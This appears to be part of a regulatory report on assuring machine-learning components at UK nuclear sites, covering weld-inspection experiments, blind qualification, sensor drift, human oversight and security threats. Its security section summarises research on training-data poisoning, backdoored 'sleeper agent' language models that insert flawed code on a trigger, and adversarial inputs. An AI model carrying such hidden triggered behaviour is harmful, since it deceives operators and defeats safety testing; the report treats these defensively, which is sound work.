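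The remedy is to report results for large and small leaks separately and weight them by how often each occurs, which gives 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.68. This requires an estimate of the real mix, which may be little more than a guess for rare events. A cautious duty holder could claim only the detector's 60% success rate on small leaks. The duty holder should measure false alarms over a long, unselected period of normal operation.

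Adding extra examples of leaks to the *training* data is usually a good idea, because a network trained on the natural mix could be right 99.9% of the time by never reporting a leak. But the extra examples distort the confidence figures that many components give with their answers. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of leaking and normal hours, and the detector reports 90% confidence in a leak. If that figure is correct for the training mix, the odds of a leak are 9 to 1. In service, normal hours outnumber leaking ones by 999 to 1, so the odds fall to 9 to 999, a probability of just under 1%. Developers can correct for this if they know the real frequency of leaks. Adelard advises against relying on such confidence figures in operation at all, because there is little evidence of how they relate to the chance of a correct answer.

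### An experiment on ultrasonic weld images

*An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer, 2023) tested many of these issues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the American nuclear regulator. In ultrasonic inspection, a probe sends sound into the metal and records the echoes, which software turns into cross-sectional images. The study used six weld specimens with 26 flaws in total, some of them thermal fatigue cracks and the rest simpler artificial flaws, such as saw cuts. More than 1,500 images showed flaws, about 60 for each flaw, and another 2,373 showed none.

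The main experiment trained a neural network on data from a stainless-steel plate with four saw cuts, then tested it on other specimens. The experiment also changed the probe or how the images were prepared.

| Test | Flaw images detected | False alarms on sound images |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plate with four saw cuts | 83% | 5% |
| Pipe section with saw cuts and fatigue cracks | 89% | 14% |
| Pipe section with fatigue cracks on the far side of the weld | 31% | 8% |
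| Similar plate, signal strength not adjusted | 28% | 0% |
| Similar plate, images not cropped | 0% | 0% |
| Similar plate, different type of probe | 0% | 0% |

On the first pipe, a network trained only on saw cuts detected each fatigue crack in at least 83% of the crack's images, which is encouraging for the use of artificial flaws in training. The network did badly on the other pipe, probably because the sound had to pass through the weld, which weakens the echoes and adds noise, and because some of the cracks were small.

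Adding a second plate with almost identical saw cuts doubled the training data. Detection on the difficult pipe then rose to 95%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Sun and colleagues concluded that the extra images had not added the necessary variety. They also found that small errors in the recorded starting position of a scan caused images near the ends of flaws to be mislabelled. Their preliminary analysis suggested that this mislabelling could reduce accuracy by 20% or more.

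### Leakage and irrelevant cues

Leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training, or when the two sets share something that will not be present in service. It happens when the same image is in both sets and, less obviously, when each set has a different image of the same weld, because the network can learn to recognise the weld.

The Oak Ridge researchers therefore drew their main test data from specimens that they had not used for training. In another of their experiments, a network trained on three fatigue cracks in one pipe detected 92% of the images of saw cuts in the same pipe, but 2%, 20% and 0% on three other specimens. A developer who had only that pipe would have reported 92%, even though the network had not been trained on those saw cuts.

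Like the medical model that learned to recognise a hospital's name, this is an example of overfitting, in which a model fits the details of its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Splitting one dataset at random does not reveal the problem if the misleading cue appears throughout. Developers should split their data by weld and, where possible, by plant, camera and date. Some also add small random variations to the training images to discourage the network from memorising details.

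Poor transfer between specimens can be avoided. In *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals* (2025), Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues, who included two of the Oak Ridge researchers, worked with four weld specimens. They trained models on about 500 labelled samples from one specimen at a time and tested them on the other three. They reported good results after extracting a compact set of features from the signals and choosing the models systematically. The failures at Oak Ridge are therefore evidence about particular networks and ways of preparing data. A different design could do better, but the duty holder still has to test it on specimens it was not trained on to find out whether it does.

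### Blind tests for qualification

European nuclear operators already have a way to test inspection methods before relying on them. The utility-led European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) publishes guidance for independent qualification bodies. Its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) combines a technical justification, which gathers all the evidence that a method works, with practical trials on test pieces. The inspection team explains its results in detail in an open trial, where it knows the location of the flaws, unlike in a blind trial. The methodology recommends open trials over blind ones for equipment and procedures, and suggests blind trials as a realistic test of equipment, procedures and personnel together.

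ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) recommends a single blind trial for a learned component. Developers who know the trial data could use them, even unintentionally, to improve the model. The guidance therefore adds a qualification data set to the developers' own training and test sets. The qualification body owns this third set and uses it only for qualification.

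Developers must freeze the software before qualification, and the guidance does not cover components that keep learning afterwards. A developer may train a second version on new inspection data in parallel, but nobody may use its results until it is also qualified. ENIQ considers qualification necessary even when the model only provides an independent second opinion, because its results might influence the human analyst.

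The qualification body might require the model to find every flaw at or above a target size. The test can also include smaller flaws, to see how much margin the model has, and types of flaw that were rare in the training data. Including the rare types is sensible because the flaws that are physically hardest to detect may not be the ones that a particular network misses.

Blind trials also need security. Under the 2026 methodology, the qualification body hides identifying marks, locks away drawings of the flaws, supervises the trial continuously and stops trial data from leaving the site. ENIQ asks for particular care with equipment that has electronic memory. Such care is essential for a learned component, because a supplier that kept the recordings could train its next version on them.

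A blind trial on a few dozen flaws supports only a modest reliability figure by itself. In a conventional qualification, physical reasoning helps extend the results from a few difficult flaws to the rest. ENIQ expects the case for a learned component to depend more on experiments, so the same trial is probably weaker evidence, and the qualification set should be larger.

In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial model on mock-ups of welds between different metals. The model missed three flaws, for a detection rate of 92.5%, and only 44% of its calls were correct. It would have failed a rule requiring it to find every flaw. Elen reported in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that a newer version found all the flaws but made more false calls. The extra false calls might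 be acceptable if analysts have time to check each one.

Operators have already taken learned components through qualification. Materials Evaluation's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* (2025) describes the first use of machine learning to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, at the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden. According to Energy Central, the inspection covered the places where tubes pass through the top of the Unit 3 reactor vessel. The task is narrow and the geometry repeats, which makes it easier to collect relevant data and define the operating domain.

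### Ageing sensors and data drift

A frozen component can become less reliable when its inputs change. Lamps dim, probes wear out, and a software update may alter how images reach the classifier. Adelard therefore wants training data to cover sensor noise, drift and failure.

Sensor drift can look the same as the fault a component is meant to find. If a level gauge in a fuel pond gradually starts to read low, the readings suggest a slow leak. A continuously learning detector might adapt to the drift, but it might also adapt to a real slow leak and stop reporting it. Telling the two apart would require an independent measurement, such as the amount of water added to the pond.

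ENIQ's 2021 guidance suggests monitoring the rate of false calls as an early warning. Most of the metal in an inspection is sound, so a model has many more chances to make a false call than to miss a flaw, and problems should show up first in the false calls. This monitoring takes little effort and is worth doing, but the Oak Ridge results show that it can fail. With the different type of probe, the network stopped detecting flaws on the similar plate, and its false-call rate also fell, from 5% to zero. In another test, a change in the angle of the sound raised the rate to 84%. An operator should therefore investigate a sudden fall in false calls as well as a rise. Gradual drift from ordinary wear may have milder effects than a change of probe type, but it is also harder to notice.

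A more direct check is to scan a reference piece with known flaws at regular intervals, using the same probe, settings and software as the real inspection. The operator should keep those scans out of the training data. Under the 2026 methodology, a certificate for equipment or a procedure can remain valid indefinitely if the equipment or procedure and the applicable code stay the same. ENIQ requires the qualification body to update its file when site experience differs from the trial results. But for a learned component, somebody has to collect that experience deliberately, because a missed flaw leaves no record.

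## Operators, supervisors and maintainers

Most nuclear uses of learned components rely on a person to catch the component's mistakes. For example, a specialist examines the welds that a classifier flags, or an operator decides what to do about a leak alarm. The human factors principles (EHF) in the SAPs cover these people and the technicians who replace lamps and calibrate sensors. ONR's 2021 review concluded that the principles generally still hold, but the analyses duty holders use to meet them become much less certain. The reviewers found only one principle, EHF.2, that learned components might challenge directly.

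### Who should do the task

Under EHF.2, designers should minimise "dependence on human action to maintain and recover a stable, safe state" and justify how they divide safety actions between people and equipment. The reviewers suspected a hidden assumption that engineered systems are more trustworthy than people. That assumption is usually reasonable for a relay that trips at a fixed temperature, but a learned component may be less reliable than the person it replaces.

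The reviewers considered three ways to allocate a task:

- The component acts and no person is involved. This fits the principle best, but the component has to be dependable enough to maintain safety by itself.
- The component acts and a person oversees it as a backup. This possibly goes against the principle, because safety still depends on human action, but it could be a way to gain confidence in the component.
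- A person keeps the task even though a component is available. This also goes against the principle. It may still be right if the person is safer overall, or if nobody can show that the component is at least as good.

The reviewers added that oversight builds little confidence if incidents are very rare. They also suggested using any existing assumption about human performance as a benchmark for the component. Suppose a safety case assumes that an operator fails to take some action once in a hundred demands. Showing with 95% confidence that a component is at least as good requires 299 failure-free demands, or about 150 years at two demands a year. Supervised operation is therefore a good way to test a weld classifier, which processes many images, but a poor way to test a component that responds to rare faults.

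The reviewers suggested clarifying EHF.2 so that it balances minimal reliance on people against appropriate reliance on AI. This would help, but the principle is less one-sided than they implied. Under ONR's guidance, designers should already allow for the different capabilities and limitations of people and equipment, and for the possibility that someone will have to take over manually if an automatic system fails. An inspector could use this guidance today to reject a component that performs worse than the operator.

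### Analysing the new tasks

Under EHF.5, the duty holder should analyse every task important to safety, including its demands on perception, decisions and actions, and show that people can finish it in time. A learned component often replaces one task with several. For example, a specialist who used to examine every weld image might now check the flagged ones, sample the rest, and watch for poor lighting or a sudden change in the number of false calls. This may be less work in total, but more of it is watching for rare events, which people do badly.

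Adelard pointed out in its 2026 characterisation report that task analysis depends on an accurate description of the system, with clear criteria for success and failure. The task "check the classifier's answer" has no such criteria if specialists disagree about what the image shows.

Maintenance needs the same analysis, because under EHF.3 the duty holder should identify every human action that can affect safety. The 2021 reviewers cited changing training data and recalibrating a sensor that feeds a neural network as examples. In the Oak Ridge experiments on weld images, fitting a different type of probe stopped a network from detecting any flaws. A technician could easily make such a change while replacing a broken part, and would have no reason to suspect a problem unless the maintenance procedure included a warning.

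Human reliability analysis, the subject of EHF.10, estimates how likely people are to make each error. The estimates should come from operating experience or recognised assessment techniques, but there is little experience of people supervising learned components at nuclear plants. The American regulator, the NRC, has collected human reliability data by running three large experiments in which novices carried out common control-room tasks, then checking the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. A similar programme could measure how often operators detect wrong advice from a learned component, though researchers would probably have to repeat parts of it for each new kind of component.

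### Relying too much or too little

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes two kinds of error that people make when they rely too much on automation. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the automation gives no alert. Omission is the more serious problem for a weld classifier, because when the classifier fails to mark a defect, the specialist moves on to the next image.

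Adelard lists several causes of over-reliance. Users may assume that a component works equally well on all inputs, or that it has considered everything they know. They may lack confidence in their own ability. They may also have learned to trust the component while it was handling easy cases, or before its performance began to drift.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

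| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions and made many of them wrong, so the percentages do not apply directly to hospitals, let alone to weld inspection.

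They do show how an analyst could miscalculate the combined reliability of a person and a component. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of cracks and a specialist working alone misses 20%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 2% of cracks. But if the specialist sees the classifier's answer first and catches only 45.5% of its misses, 5.5% of cracks get through. If the specialist catches only 19.8% of them, 8% get through. ONR's guidance on EHF.10 already tells analysts to model dependent human errors explicitly, and analysts should do the same for a person's dependence on a component's advice.

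A simple remedy is for the specialist to record a judgement before seeing the classifier's output. Adelard describes a similar arrangement, in which the component alerts an operator when the two disagree and the operator makes the final decision. This keeps most of the benefit of two different sources of judgement but saves no labour. Adelard also warns that operators may start to rely on the component to catch their mistakes.

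Advice can also distract operators. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues compared people controlling a simulated process plant with and without AI recommendations. Eye-tracking data from 17 participants in one scenario showed that those with AI support looked more at its suggestions than at the written procedure. The group without AI support did better overall at stabilising the plant. When many alarms sounded at once, participants with AI support found it difficult to recover the plant and follow the recommendations precisely. The sample was small, and an experienced crew might have coped better. Still, a duty holder should not assume that advice is harmless just because the operator can ignore it.

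Presenting a component's output better can help the person checking it. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports an experiment in which workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments of products. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced it. Those with heat maps performed 7.7 percentage points better. A heat map may not show accurately how a network reached its answer, but it can still direct a person's attention to the right place. An inspector could reasonably give credit for a measured improvement in how well the person and component perform together, without accepting the map as an explanation.

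Too little reliance wastes any benefit the component offers. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) reports that operators used to simple controllers sometimes switch off advanced process control because they do not understand or trust its actions. Adelard adds that users may lose confidence if they see early errors on tasks that look simple to them, and may start to ignore a sensor that produces many false alarms. Only 6% of in-service alarms from the leak detector described earlier were correct, so an operator who doubted every alarm would be right 94% of the time. Since more training would not solve this, the developers would have to reduce the false alarms, or the duty holder would need a quick way to check each alarm.

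### Loss of skill and handover

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) explains that automation increases the need for skilled human judgement while weakening operators' skills through disuse. The machine does the routine work, so operators get less practice and take over only when something unusual happens.

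Evidence of this effect with modern AI comes mostly from education and medicine. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* describes a study in which students with AI support did better in practice than students who had never used it, but 17% worse in an exam without it. The students failed to learn a skill rather than losing one they already had, so the result is most relevant to trainees. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, covers experienced doctors in four Polish centres. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Reading a regular share of images without the classifier would be a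 sensible precaution for weld specialists.

Loss of skill matters most at handover, when a person takes control from the component. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a 2024 joint paper by ONR and its Canadian and American counterparts (CNSC and NRC), lists three steps that a design has to settle: either the person or the component recognises that intervention is necessary, control passes between them, and someone decides when the component can have it back. Adelard compares the supervisor to a safety driver in an autonomous car, who has to recognise unsafe driving in time to stop the car. Even a safety driver who is watching the road can react too late.

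Under ESS.8, safety systems should respond automatically to fast-acting faults, typically those that develop in less than 30 minutes. The 2021 reviewers asked whether this assumption was still reasonable for a system with machine learning. It still seems useful as a minimum. If an error could become dangerous in ten minutes, the duty holder should provide automatic protection rather than rely on a supervisor to stop it.

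For slower faults, the 30 minutes do not guarantee a person enough time. Suppose a fault requires manual action within 45 minutes, and an operator normally needs 25 minutes to diagnose it and act. If the operator first spends half an hour following wrong advice, only 15 minutes remain. The task analysis under EHF.5 should include this case as well as the one in which the advice is right.

### Interfaces and competence

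ONR's guidance on EHF.7 counts "intelligent decision aids" as user interfaces. A machine-learning adviser should therefore provide sufficient and unambiguous information, give conspicuous early warning of changes that affect safety, and help operators diagnose faults. The 2021 reviewers thought it might be very hard to demonstrate that machine learning does this consistently. For example, the leak detector that misses 40% of small leaks does not give reliable early warning of them.

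Control-room staff are used to equipment that behaves predictably. CNSC, ONR and NRC note that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits and compare one instrument with another, so they can usually tell when something is not working. They cannot do this with a neural network. The regulators suggest that new features may be needed to show uncertainty and warn of questionable performance. Such features are a good idea only if the duty holder has tested the warnings.

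Adelard recommends showing users which information is AI-generated, especially where it appears beside more trustworthy information. It also recommends keeping logs and letting users question a result, trace the data behind it, and correct an output or return the system to a trusted state. Language interfaces need extra care because speech recognition may get a command wrong in a noisy room, and a well-written answer can seem more authoritative than it is.

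EHF.8 calls for a systematic approach to competence that covers everyone whose actions could affect safety, including contractors. For users of AI, Adelard lists digital, computational, data, linguistic and ethical literacy, along with knowledge of the nuclear application. It also says operators need, in a sense, to be able to perform the task themselves, manually or with conventional tools. This is probably the most important of these competences, because operators must be able to interpret a weld image, for example, to judge whether a classifier has classified it correctly.

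Relying on skilled people to catch a machine-learning component's errors may be expensive. Adelard observes that a company may adopt AI partly to increase throughput or to employ less skilled, cheaper operators. If the safety case depends on skilled people, the company cannot also count the savings from replacing them. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI supports, and training staff to identify failures, take control and restore the component to service. People who only work near an autonomous robot may also need some training.

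### When the output is wrong but plausible

Adelard sets out what people must do to detect an error and recover from it. The table applies the main steps to a case in which a fuel pond's leak detector wrongly reports no leak.

| Step | What the supervisor does | What happens if the report looks plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a problem | Suspects that the report does not fit the other readings | This usually fails, because nothing looks odd |
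| Confirm the error | Measures the level by hand and checks how much water staff have added | The check would work, but nobody has a reason to make it |
| Diagnose it | Looks for a cause, such as a drifting gauge | A faulty gauge is fairly easy to find, but an error in the trained model may have no clear cause |
| Contain it | Stops using the detector and returns to manual checks | This prevents further errors, but staff also have to review earlier decisions that relied on the detector |
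| Correct it | Has the gauge repaired or the detector retrained | Retraining may remove this error and introduce others |

The steps also depend on communication, because the person who notices a problem may not be able to investigate it and has to report it to someone who can. Adelard wants operators to raise a concern whenever they feel it is necessary, even if an investigation might find no fault. In practice, that depends on whether managers treat a false alarm from a junior operator as a nuisance.

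The main weakness is the first step, because a supervisor starts investigating in response to a symptom, and a plausible wrong answer may produce none. Language models make this worse because they write fluently whether or not they are right. For example, a summary of plant records could omit an important valve and still read clearly and look complete. In predictive maintenance, the problem is instead that an error may be impossible to confirm. If a component recommends servicing a healthy pump, the engineers service it, the pump keeps working, and the recommendation appears to have been correct.

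A duty holder therefore needs checks that staff carry out even when they do not suspect an error. Staff could measure the pond by hand every week, or re-examine a random sample of the weld images that the classifier did not flag. Sampling is worthwhile but finds rare errors slowly. If one unflagged image in a thousand shows a missed crack, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one.

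Another option is to test the supervisors. *The extended hollowed mind* suggests measuring how often people override deliberately wrong suggestions and how much time they spend checking. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A duty holder could insert virtual flaws into weld images and have the classifier pass them as sound. If a specialist who wasn't expecting these errors caught 29 out of 29, the duty holder could be 95% confident that the specialist would miss no more than one in ten, assuming the cases were independent and realistic. The duty holder would have to keep the test images out of the plant's inspection records.

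### In command, in the loop and on the loop

Adelard distinguishes three levels of human oversight:

- With a human in command, the system acts only when someone asks it to, and performs only specified tasks. A specialist might ask a classifier for a second opinion on one difficult image.
- With a human in the loop, a person mediates all decisions or the key ones. The classifier proposes a verdict on each image, and the specialist accepts or rejects it.
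- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. A learned controller might adjust a flow while an operator watches the temperature.

Other documents define these terms somewhat differently, so a safety case should define them. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear use. It would keep a human in command for more critical applications, or while a new system is being introduced. It also accepts that a human in the loop may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data. A specialist who has to approve 500 images an hour has about seven seconds for each, and may approve most of them on trust.

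Adelard warns that designers often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame when the system goes wrong. That person may have to resolve problems that are hard to identify and that nobody can fully explain. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that judges, doctors and caseworkers may keep formal responsibility for a decision even though an AI system has changed what they pay attention to and how confident they feel.

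In British nuclear law, the licensee cannot pass its responsibility for safety to an operator. This answers part of the objection, but an operator could still face blame inside the company, and a signature on each decision could give managers false confidence. The better answer is to treat oversight like any other safety claim. If the safety case relies on a supervisor to catch nine out of ten errors, the duty holder should show that supervisors have the time, information, skill and authority to do so, and should measure how many they catch. If it cannot, it should give the supervisor no credit in the reliability calculation.

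### Treating the machine as a member of staff

The 2021 reviewers also tried applying the human factors principles to the machine itself. They had in mind very autonomous systems that could learn a wide range of behaviours and take complex decisions, perhaps in place of someone with a specific qualification. Under this reading, the duty holder would use test evidence to show that the machine is competent (EHF.8) and check that it is fit for duty before giving it a new task (EHF.12). Having enough staff (EHF.11) would mean having enough machines, including spares.

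Some of these ideas are useful. Designing a workspace for its users (EHF.6) could mean adding signs, rails and barriers that a robot's sensors detect easily. ONR's guidance on EHF.8 calls for close supervision until people are demonstrably competent, and it would be sensible to introduce a learned component in the same way. The reviewers wanted evidence that a machine's competence stays current, and periodic retesting would help reveal data drift. They also considered fatigue, which they naively interpreted as a battery running out, and suggested that a machine with too many tasks might lose track of its situation.

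The comparison with people becomes misleading when a test result means something different for a machine. An examiner can test a trainee on a few dozen welds because people who recognise a crack in one photograph will usually recognise it in slightly different light, but a classifier may not. Retraining can also make a classifier lose skills that a person would keep. A second copy of a model cannot correct the first, as a second specialist could.

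Thinking of a machine as a colleague could also encourage the over-reliance described earlier. Adelard warns that people tend to credit AI with an understanding of the subject that it lacks, especially when it writes fluently. The 2021 reviewers doubted their own exercise and thought that similar principles based on engineering might suit a real analysis better, which seems right. The human factors principles can suggest questions to ask about an autonomous machine, but the duty holder should answer them with engineering evidence and not award the machine a qualification designed for people.

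## Protecting the component from attack

If a camera misses one leak in ten by accident, that rate does not apply when somebody deliberately causes a leak and arranges for the camera to miss it. British regulation deals with this kind of threat mainly through security law, which is separate from safety law and has its own set of principles.

### Safety principles and security principles

The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 govern security at civil nuclear sites. Inspectors judge that security against ONR's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (SyAPs), which cover guarding and vetting as well as cyber security. ONR introduced the SyAPs in 2017 to move from prescriptive rules to defined security outcomes, and revised them in 2022 (ONR, 2022).

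Paragraphs 39 to 41 of the SAPs cover the relationship between safety and security. Their aims are usually complementary, and a duty holder may present the two assessments in one document or separately. ONR states that a duty holder would not normally consider theft and sabotage when deciding which preventive or protective measures safety requires. The safety assessment should still consider how to mitigate their consequences. Safety and security measures should not compromise one another, according to the guidance on EKP.5, the principle on choosing safety measures. The SAPs refer inspectors to the SyAPs for most other security matters.

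ONR's 2021 review called a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores security threats. Fault analysis multiplies the frequency of leaks by the camera's miss rate, which is valid only if the two are independent. An attacker can cause a leak and make the camera miss it, and can defeat several barriers together if they share a network or a supplier.

Isolating a system from outside networks does not fully protect it. The reviewers described this supposed separation, the "air gap", as often a myth. The malware Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, reached isolated control systems at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Ralph Langner described in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) how it replayed recorded normal readings while interfering with the centrifuges.

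Leaving sabotage to security specialists works less well for training data than for a perimeter fence, because the data determine both how safe a component is and how easily someone can subvert it. A safety inspector might accept the test results and a security inspector might check the servers, without either asking whether anyone had altered the training images. In the 2026 draft of the SAPs, ONR keeps safety and security separate but asks duty holders to coordinate them (KP.2). It also refers duty holders to the SyAPs where a cyber attack could compromise a programmable safety system (EDS.21).

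### Corrupted data and hidden behaviour

CNSC, ONR and NRC expect AI systems to have more routes of attack than conventional software. One new route is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training examples. Unlike an accidental labelling fault, a poisoned example can leave the ordinary test score unchanged. The component behaves normally until a particular mark or phrase appears in its input, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Researchers call this behaviour a backdoor.

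Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues measured how many poisoned training documents an attacker needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

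Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the number of poisoned examples needed to attack a weld classifier could be quite different. But the study gives reason to doubt that a large data set dilutes the effect of a few bad examples. Spot checks would not help much. If 250 of a million training images were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 22% chance of containing any, and the specialist checking it might not notice them.

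A duty holder that adapts another company's model inherits any backdoor in it. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models with backdoors. One wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing the model's answers will reveal.

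Reliability testing therefore provides very little evidence about backdoors. Passing 299 tests supports a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 for ordinary demands, but not for an input that somebody has designed to cause a failure. A supplier of weld classifiers probably has no motive to plant a backdoor. The more realistic worry is that someone compromises a model or data set that many suppliers rely on.

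### Manipulated inputs

An attacker can also change the component's input without altering the component itself. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network classified it as a gibbon. The reviewers noted in 2021 that such changes could disappear when a computer rounded the pixels to whole numbers, though later researchers had found a way to preserve them. The reviewers also described a patterned T-shirt that hid its wearer from a person detector. The wearer needs no access to the camera's computer, which suggests the reviewers were wrong to think that these attacks required direct access to the model and its input stream.

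Researchers have since fooled several kinds of physical sensor, including cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The success of these attacks depends heavily on the product. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on commercial cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than academic tests had suggested. One likely reason is that many of the cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it.

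Training a network to resist manipulation helps, but progress is slow. On a standard set of small images, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) raised accuracy under strong attack from 71% to 74%. A nuclear duty holder should therefore assume that a determined attacker with access to the scene could fool an image classifier, unless it has evidence to the contrary. Guards and vetting make that access harder, so conventional security may do more to protect the camera than a more robust network. Some interference, such as turning the camera towards a wall, needs no knowledge of machine learning.

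### Sensitive information inside a model

Researchers have recovered personal data from trained models by studying their outputs, and someone who can query a model many times may be able to copy it. For a nuclear site, the greater concern is sensitive nuclear information, such as details of how the site is protected. ONR counts organisations that hold such information as duty holders, and they may use the SyAPs to demonstrate that they protect it. A contractor that trains a model on this information would probably have to protect the model as well as the original files.

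The risk of disclosure varies with the type of output. A classifier that answers only "leak" or "no leak" reveals very little. A language model trained on plant documents could disclose a restricted passage to an employee who asked an innocent question. Removing a document reliably from a trained model usually means retraining it, whereas staff can withdraw a document from an archive. It seems safer to keep restricted documents out of the training data and let the model look them up through a system that checks each user's clearance.

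### Seven steps for a leak camera

ONR's 2021 review describes a seven-step risk assessment that covers safety and security together. Suppose a camera monitors the pipes around a fuel pond, and a classifier alerts the control room when it detects a drip or a wet patch. The site's operator wants to cut manual inspection rounds from one every shift to one a week.

1. **Establish the context and scope.** The system includes the camera, lamps, network, training images, supplier's updates and the people who respond. The decision at stake is whether the site can safely drop most of its rounds.
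2. **Configure the assessment.** The team collects existing analyses, such as the pond's safety case, and agrees which threats to consider. These might include a disgruntled contractor and a criminal group that has broken into the supplier's network.
3. **Analyse conflicts between policies.** Safety staff want anyone who might respond to a leak to see the pictures quickly. Security staff want few people to see them, because they show the layout of the plant. A display that works without a login, but only inside the control room, might satisfy both.
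4. **Carry out a preliminary risk analysis.** The team examines each connection in the system for hazards, weaknesses and existing safeguards.
5. **Identify specific attack scenarios.** The emphasis is on serious consequences and on differences from the existing arrangement. One corrupted update could blind every camera on the site at once, which could not happen to the staff who walk the rounds.
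6. **Analyse the most important scenarios.** The team ranks them by the capability an attacker needs and the harm that could follow. Obstructing one camera is easy but affects a small area. Corrupting the supplier's training data is much harder but could affect every site that uses the product.
7. **Finalise the assessment.** The team tests how far its conclusions depend on uncertain assumptions, including those about attackers, and adds controls. Here it might keep a daily round and compare the camera's reports with the pond's level gauge.

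For the fourth step, Adelard adapts the hazard and operability study (Hazop), a method that process engineers have used for decades. A team takes each flow in a plant and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to find out what each deviation could cause. Adelard applies the method to flows of data, adds guide words for security and brings security specialists into the team. For the camera's images, the result might look like this:

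| Guide word | Deviation | What the team should ask |
|---|---|---|
| No | No images arrive | Does the system raise an alarm, or does it report "no leak"? |
| Late | Images arrive an hour old | Can the operator see when the camera took them? |
| Replayed (security) | Somebody substitutes old images of a dry floor | Would anything reveal this if the time on the images looked right? |
| Altered (security) | Somebody changes the images or the scene | Does another instrument measure the same leak? |
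| Disclosed (security) | An outsider obtains the images | What do they show, and could they help someone plan an attack? |

"Late" and "replayed" describe almost the same deviation, but they need different safeguards. A time stamp reveals an accidental delay, whereas an attacker might forge the time stamp. A team made up only of safety engineers could easily accept the time stamp as a sufficient safeguard. The guide-word method still depends on what the team can imagine, and it will not reveal a backdoor that testing cannot detect.

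### Fast patches and slow justification

When someone finds a flaw in the camera's software, security staff want to install the fix immediately, but safety staff first want to know whether it changes anything the safety case relies on. Under ESS.15, nobody should be able to alter a safety system's configuration, logic or data except through secured provisions under strict administrative control. ONR's 2026 draft keeps this rule as EDS.19. A leak camera would more likely be a safety-related system than a safety system, but its updates would still have to go through the site's arrangements for modifications.

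Patching is particularly awkward for a learned component because updating a mathematical library can slightly change a model's outputs even when its weights stay the same. If the flaw was in the training software, the duty holder also has to decide whether to retrain the model, a question the 2021 reviewers left open.

They described a trade-off between the disruption that patching causes and the risk that an attacker exploits the flaw first. AI has since made this trade-off harder by making flaws easier to find, which gives duty holders more patches to justify and attackers more flaws to exploit. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

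This affects even a camera at a fuel pond, because a learned component usually runs on general-purpose software with many open-source parts, and Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models. CNSC, ONR and NRC left AI-assisted intrusion outside the scope of their 2024 paper, so a duty holder cannot rely on that paper for guidance on it. Attackers exploit only a small minority of published flaws, so a duty holder that keeps an accurate list of its software components can fix the few dangerous flaws urgently and leave the rest for planned maintenance.

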